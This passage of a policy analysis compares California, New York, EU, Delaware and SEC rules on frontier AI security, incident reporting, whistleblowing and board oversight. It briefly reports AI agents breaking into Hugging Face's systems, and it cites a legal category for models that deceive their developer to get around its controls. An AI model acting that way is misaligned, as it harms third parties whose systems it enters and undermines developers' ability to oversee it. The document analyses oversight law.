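| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |

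The two American laws mostly hold companies to their own security promises. California's attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its published framework, but not from one that openly promises little, so developers have an incentive to write vague policies. The European code sets a firmer minimum, roughly comparable to RAND's SL3, but lets the company decide whether a foreign intelligence service is an "expected" threat.

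The definition of a reportable incident matters more. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The version of RAISE that legislators passed in June 2025 would have covered theft that clearly raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Under the European code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including the copying of its weights, within five days. The European approach makes more sense for a frontier model, because a warning is most useful before the thief has used the model.

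It is also unclear whether OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would count in California. Because it injured nobody, it would count only under a separate provision, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

SB 53 is stronger on internal deployment. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so the state receives information about models that may never be released. However, the office relies on the companies' own assessments, because the Act gives it no power to inspect the models.

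California also has the most specific rule for getting a warning to directors. A large developer must give its safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers, send monthly updates on its response to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding anyone the report accuses. This would let warnings bypass the executive who decides what goes into the board's papers, but quarterly sharing is slow when agents are breaking into another company.

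The Act's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer in the earlier example, whose team used an agent to tidy up code, would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. The Act also lists who may receive a protected report, including the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list, so an employee who takes a concern to one of them cannot count on this protection.

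### Enforcement and federal pre-emption

A fine of $1 million would matter little to a company worth more than $1 trillion, but a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could face a European fine of up to $1.5 billion. The EU's AI Office can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the company to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. SB 53 gives no official comparable powers, although California's attorney general has more direct influence over OpenAI through a separate agreement about its foundation.

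The AI Office has held its full enforcement powers only since August 2026, and it needs specialists to use them. artificialintelligenceact.eu supports a proposal to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. A unit of that size would still have to examine companies that each employ thousands of people. And if a model were withdrawn from Europe, the company could still use it in California.

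Private lawsuits may test California's SB 53 before regulators do. Duball describes a class action over the Hugging Face incident that accuses OpenAI of violating the state's computer fraud law. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so the plaintiffs cite it to support their computer fraud claim, arguing that the agents' autonomy is not a sufficient defence.

Federal law could still displace the state rules. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A court or Congress could override a state law, but the president cannot repeal one by executive order. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes a plan, proposed but not enacted,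 to pre-empt state AI laws.

At the end of September, Duball reported that Congress was still at an impasse and that Trump opposed federal legislation on AI safety. If federal law pre-empted the state rules without replacing them, the accord would be left as the main safety instrument in the United States, and the requirements for an anonymous channel and reports on internal use would be lost. This uncertainty gives companies a reason to treat the state rules as a minimum and write the same protections into their own charters and contracts.

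### Directors' duty of oversight

Whatever Congress does, Delaware's courts require directors to try in good faith to set up a system that brings them information about serious risks. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, explained this duty in the 1996 *Caremark* case, in which shareholders of a health-care company sued its directors after employees' illegal conduct cost it about $250 million. Later decisions established that directors breach the duty if they have no such system at all, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings.

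Both kinds of oversight claim require bad faith, which is why they rarely succeed. Delaware lets companies protect directors from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, and the courts treat a bad-faith failure of oversight as disloyalty. Shareholders usually sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to the people it harmed.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that courts could still enforce the duty. The ice-cream maker Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received alarming test results, but its board had no committee or regular process for food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only food. General discussions of operations and compliance with routine inspections did not amount to board oversight.

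The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular way of hearing about it. The plaintiffs also alleged that directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to reforms that included adding a director with safety experience.

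AI safety is arguably as central to a frontier developer as food safety was to Blue Bell. A board that never discussed it, or had no way to learn of dangerous test results, would be in a weak legal position if the company's model caused a disaster. *Marchand* therefore gives directors a good legal reason to create a safety committee and record what it does.

Shareholders have found it harder to hold directors liable for cybersecurity failures. In 2020 SolarWinds, which makes software for managing computer networks, discovered that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, and as many as 18,000 customers had installed them. Shareholders sued, pointing out that the board had received no cybersecurity reports from its committees in the 26 months before the attack. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the decision the next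 year.

The SolarWinds board had assigned cybersecurity to a committee, which had received at least one briefing. The court considered this oversight poor but did not find that it amounted to bad faith. The hackers who committed the crime were outsiders, whereas in successful suits against directors the company itself had usually broken a law or regulation. The SolarWinds plaintiffs could not show that directors had knowingly let the company break one, and the court was reluctant to punish directors for misjudging a business risk. Facebook's directors, by contrast, faced a claim over users' data based on the company's alleged violation of a federal order. They settled during the trial in July 2025.

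SB 53 could narrow this gap because it now requires large developers in California to follow their own published frameworks, including their security practices. If directors knew that managers were ignoring those practices and did nothing, shareholders could argue that the board knowingly let the company break the law, though they would still have to prove what the directors knew.

Shareholders often inspect a company's records before they sue. In March 2025, Delaware made proof harder to get by limiting most inspections to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. A warning that management kept out of those documents may never come to light. Duball mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's managers ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face incident. If those concerns never reached the directors, they would be weak evidence of bad faith by the board,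 even if the managers' failure was serious.

The case law thus gives directors strong reasons to have a reporting system but weak reasons to make it a good one. A committee that meets each quarter and sees a chart turn from amber to green would probably satisfy a court. (Executives owe a duty of oversight too, as a Delaware court confirmed in 2023 in a case about McDonald's, so a senior manager who consciously buries a warning can also face a claim.)

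### What listed companies must tell investors

Anthropic became subject to the same disclosure rules as Alphabet and Meta when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. OpenAI is still not subject to them. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

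Rules that the SEC adopted in 2023 require a listed US company to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company may leave out technical details that would hamper its response to the incident, and the US attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety.

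Each company must also describe its security governance in its annual report, including which directors oversee cyber risk, how they learn about it, and what relevant experience the responsible managers have. This is one of the few American rules that cover board governance and security together. The descriptions tend to be general, but outsiders can compare them with later events. For example, if a company reports that a committee receives quarterly briefings, an investor can ask after a breach what the last briefing contained.

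These rules protect investors, whose interests can differ from the public's. A stolen research model with no commercial future might be very dangerous but have little effect on the share price, though the theft of Anthropic's best weights would surely matter to both groups. The rules also define an incident by the danger to the company's own systems or information. If a company's agents broke into somebody else's servers and left its own unharmed, the company might not have to report the break-in as an incident, though it could still have to warn investors about lawsuits.

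Duball reports that Anthropic's share prospectus warned that errors, misalignment or security exploits could have real-world consequences. Such warnings help protect a company from investors' claims that it failed to disclose risks, but they do not make the model safer.

The SEC can fine companies and sue over misleading statements, but its record on cybersecurity is mixed. In 2023 it sued SolarWinds and its head of security for allegedly misleading investors about the company's defences. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. A head of security may therefore have less to fear from the SEC than seemed likely in 2023, and so feel less pressure to be frank in disclosures.

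### One theft under each set of rules

| Instrument | Who can see a failure | Who can order a repair | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The internal team, the auditor and the board committee; the task force if the company reports an incident | The board committee | No set penalty; bad publicity and possible government pressure |
| Planned standards body | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |
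| Frontier AI audit | The auditors, and whoever receives their report | The board | A critical opinion, or the auditors resign |
| SB 53 | State officials, through company reports and whistleblowers | The board; the Act gives officials no power to halt a model | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | A new office in New York's financial regulator, mainly through company reports | The board; the Act no longer bans dangerous releases | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million |
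| EU AI Act and code | The AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate models | The AI Office | Fines, and restriction or withdrawal in Europe |
| Delaware oversight duty | Shareholders, mostly through formal board records | The board; a settlement can include reforms | Directors may owe damages if shareholders prove bad faith |
| Securities disclosure | Investors and the SEC | The SEC can require better disclosure but not better security | Fines and lawsuits |

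Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an unreleased model from a listed American company on 1 March. The company discovers the theft on 1 June, and nobody is yet known to have been harmed.

SB 53's deadline for reporting incidents would not apply, because the theft has caused no death or injury. California's attorney general could act only if the company had broken its published security practices or misled the public about them, and would first have to learn of the theft. The White House's notice concerns misbehaving AI, so it may not cover a human thief. If the model fell under the European code, the company would have until 6 June to tell the AI Office, which could investigate but could not recover the stolen copy. The company would have to tell investors within four business days of deciding that the theft was material, unless the US attorney general agreed to a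 delay. Shareholders could then sue the directors, who would probably win if a committee had been receiving security reports.

The public might therefore learn of the theft from a notice to investors. If the company were private, as OpenAI is, no American rule described here would clearly require it to tell the public.

Every reporting deadline also starts only after the company knows something is wrong. The thieves would have had the model for three months before any deadline began to run, and if the company's monitoring never detected the theft, no deadline ever would. The AI Office, or an auditor whose contract covered security, could ask for evidence of good monitoring beforehand. In the United States, the company's own directors are still best placed to insist on that evidence.
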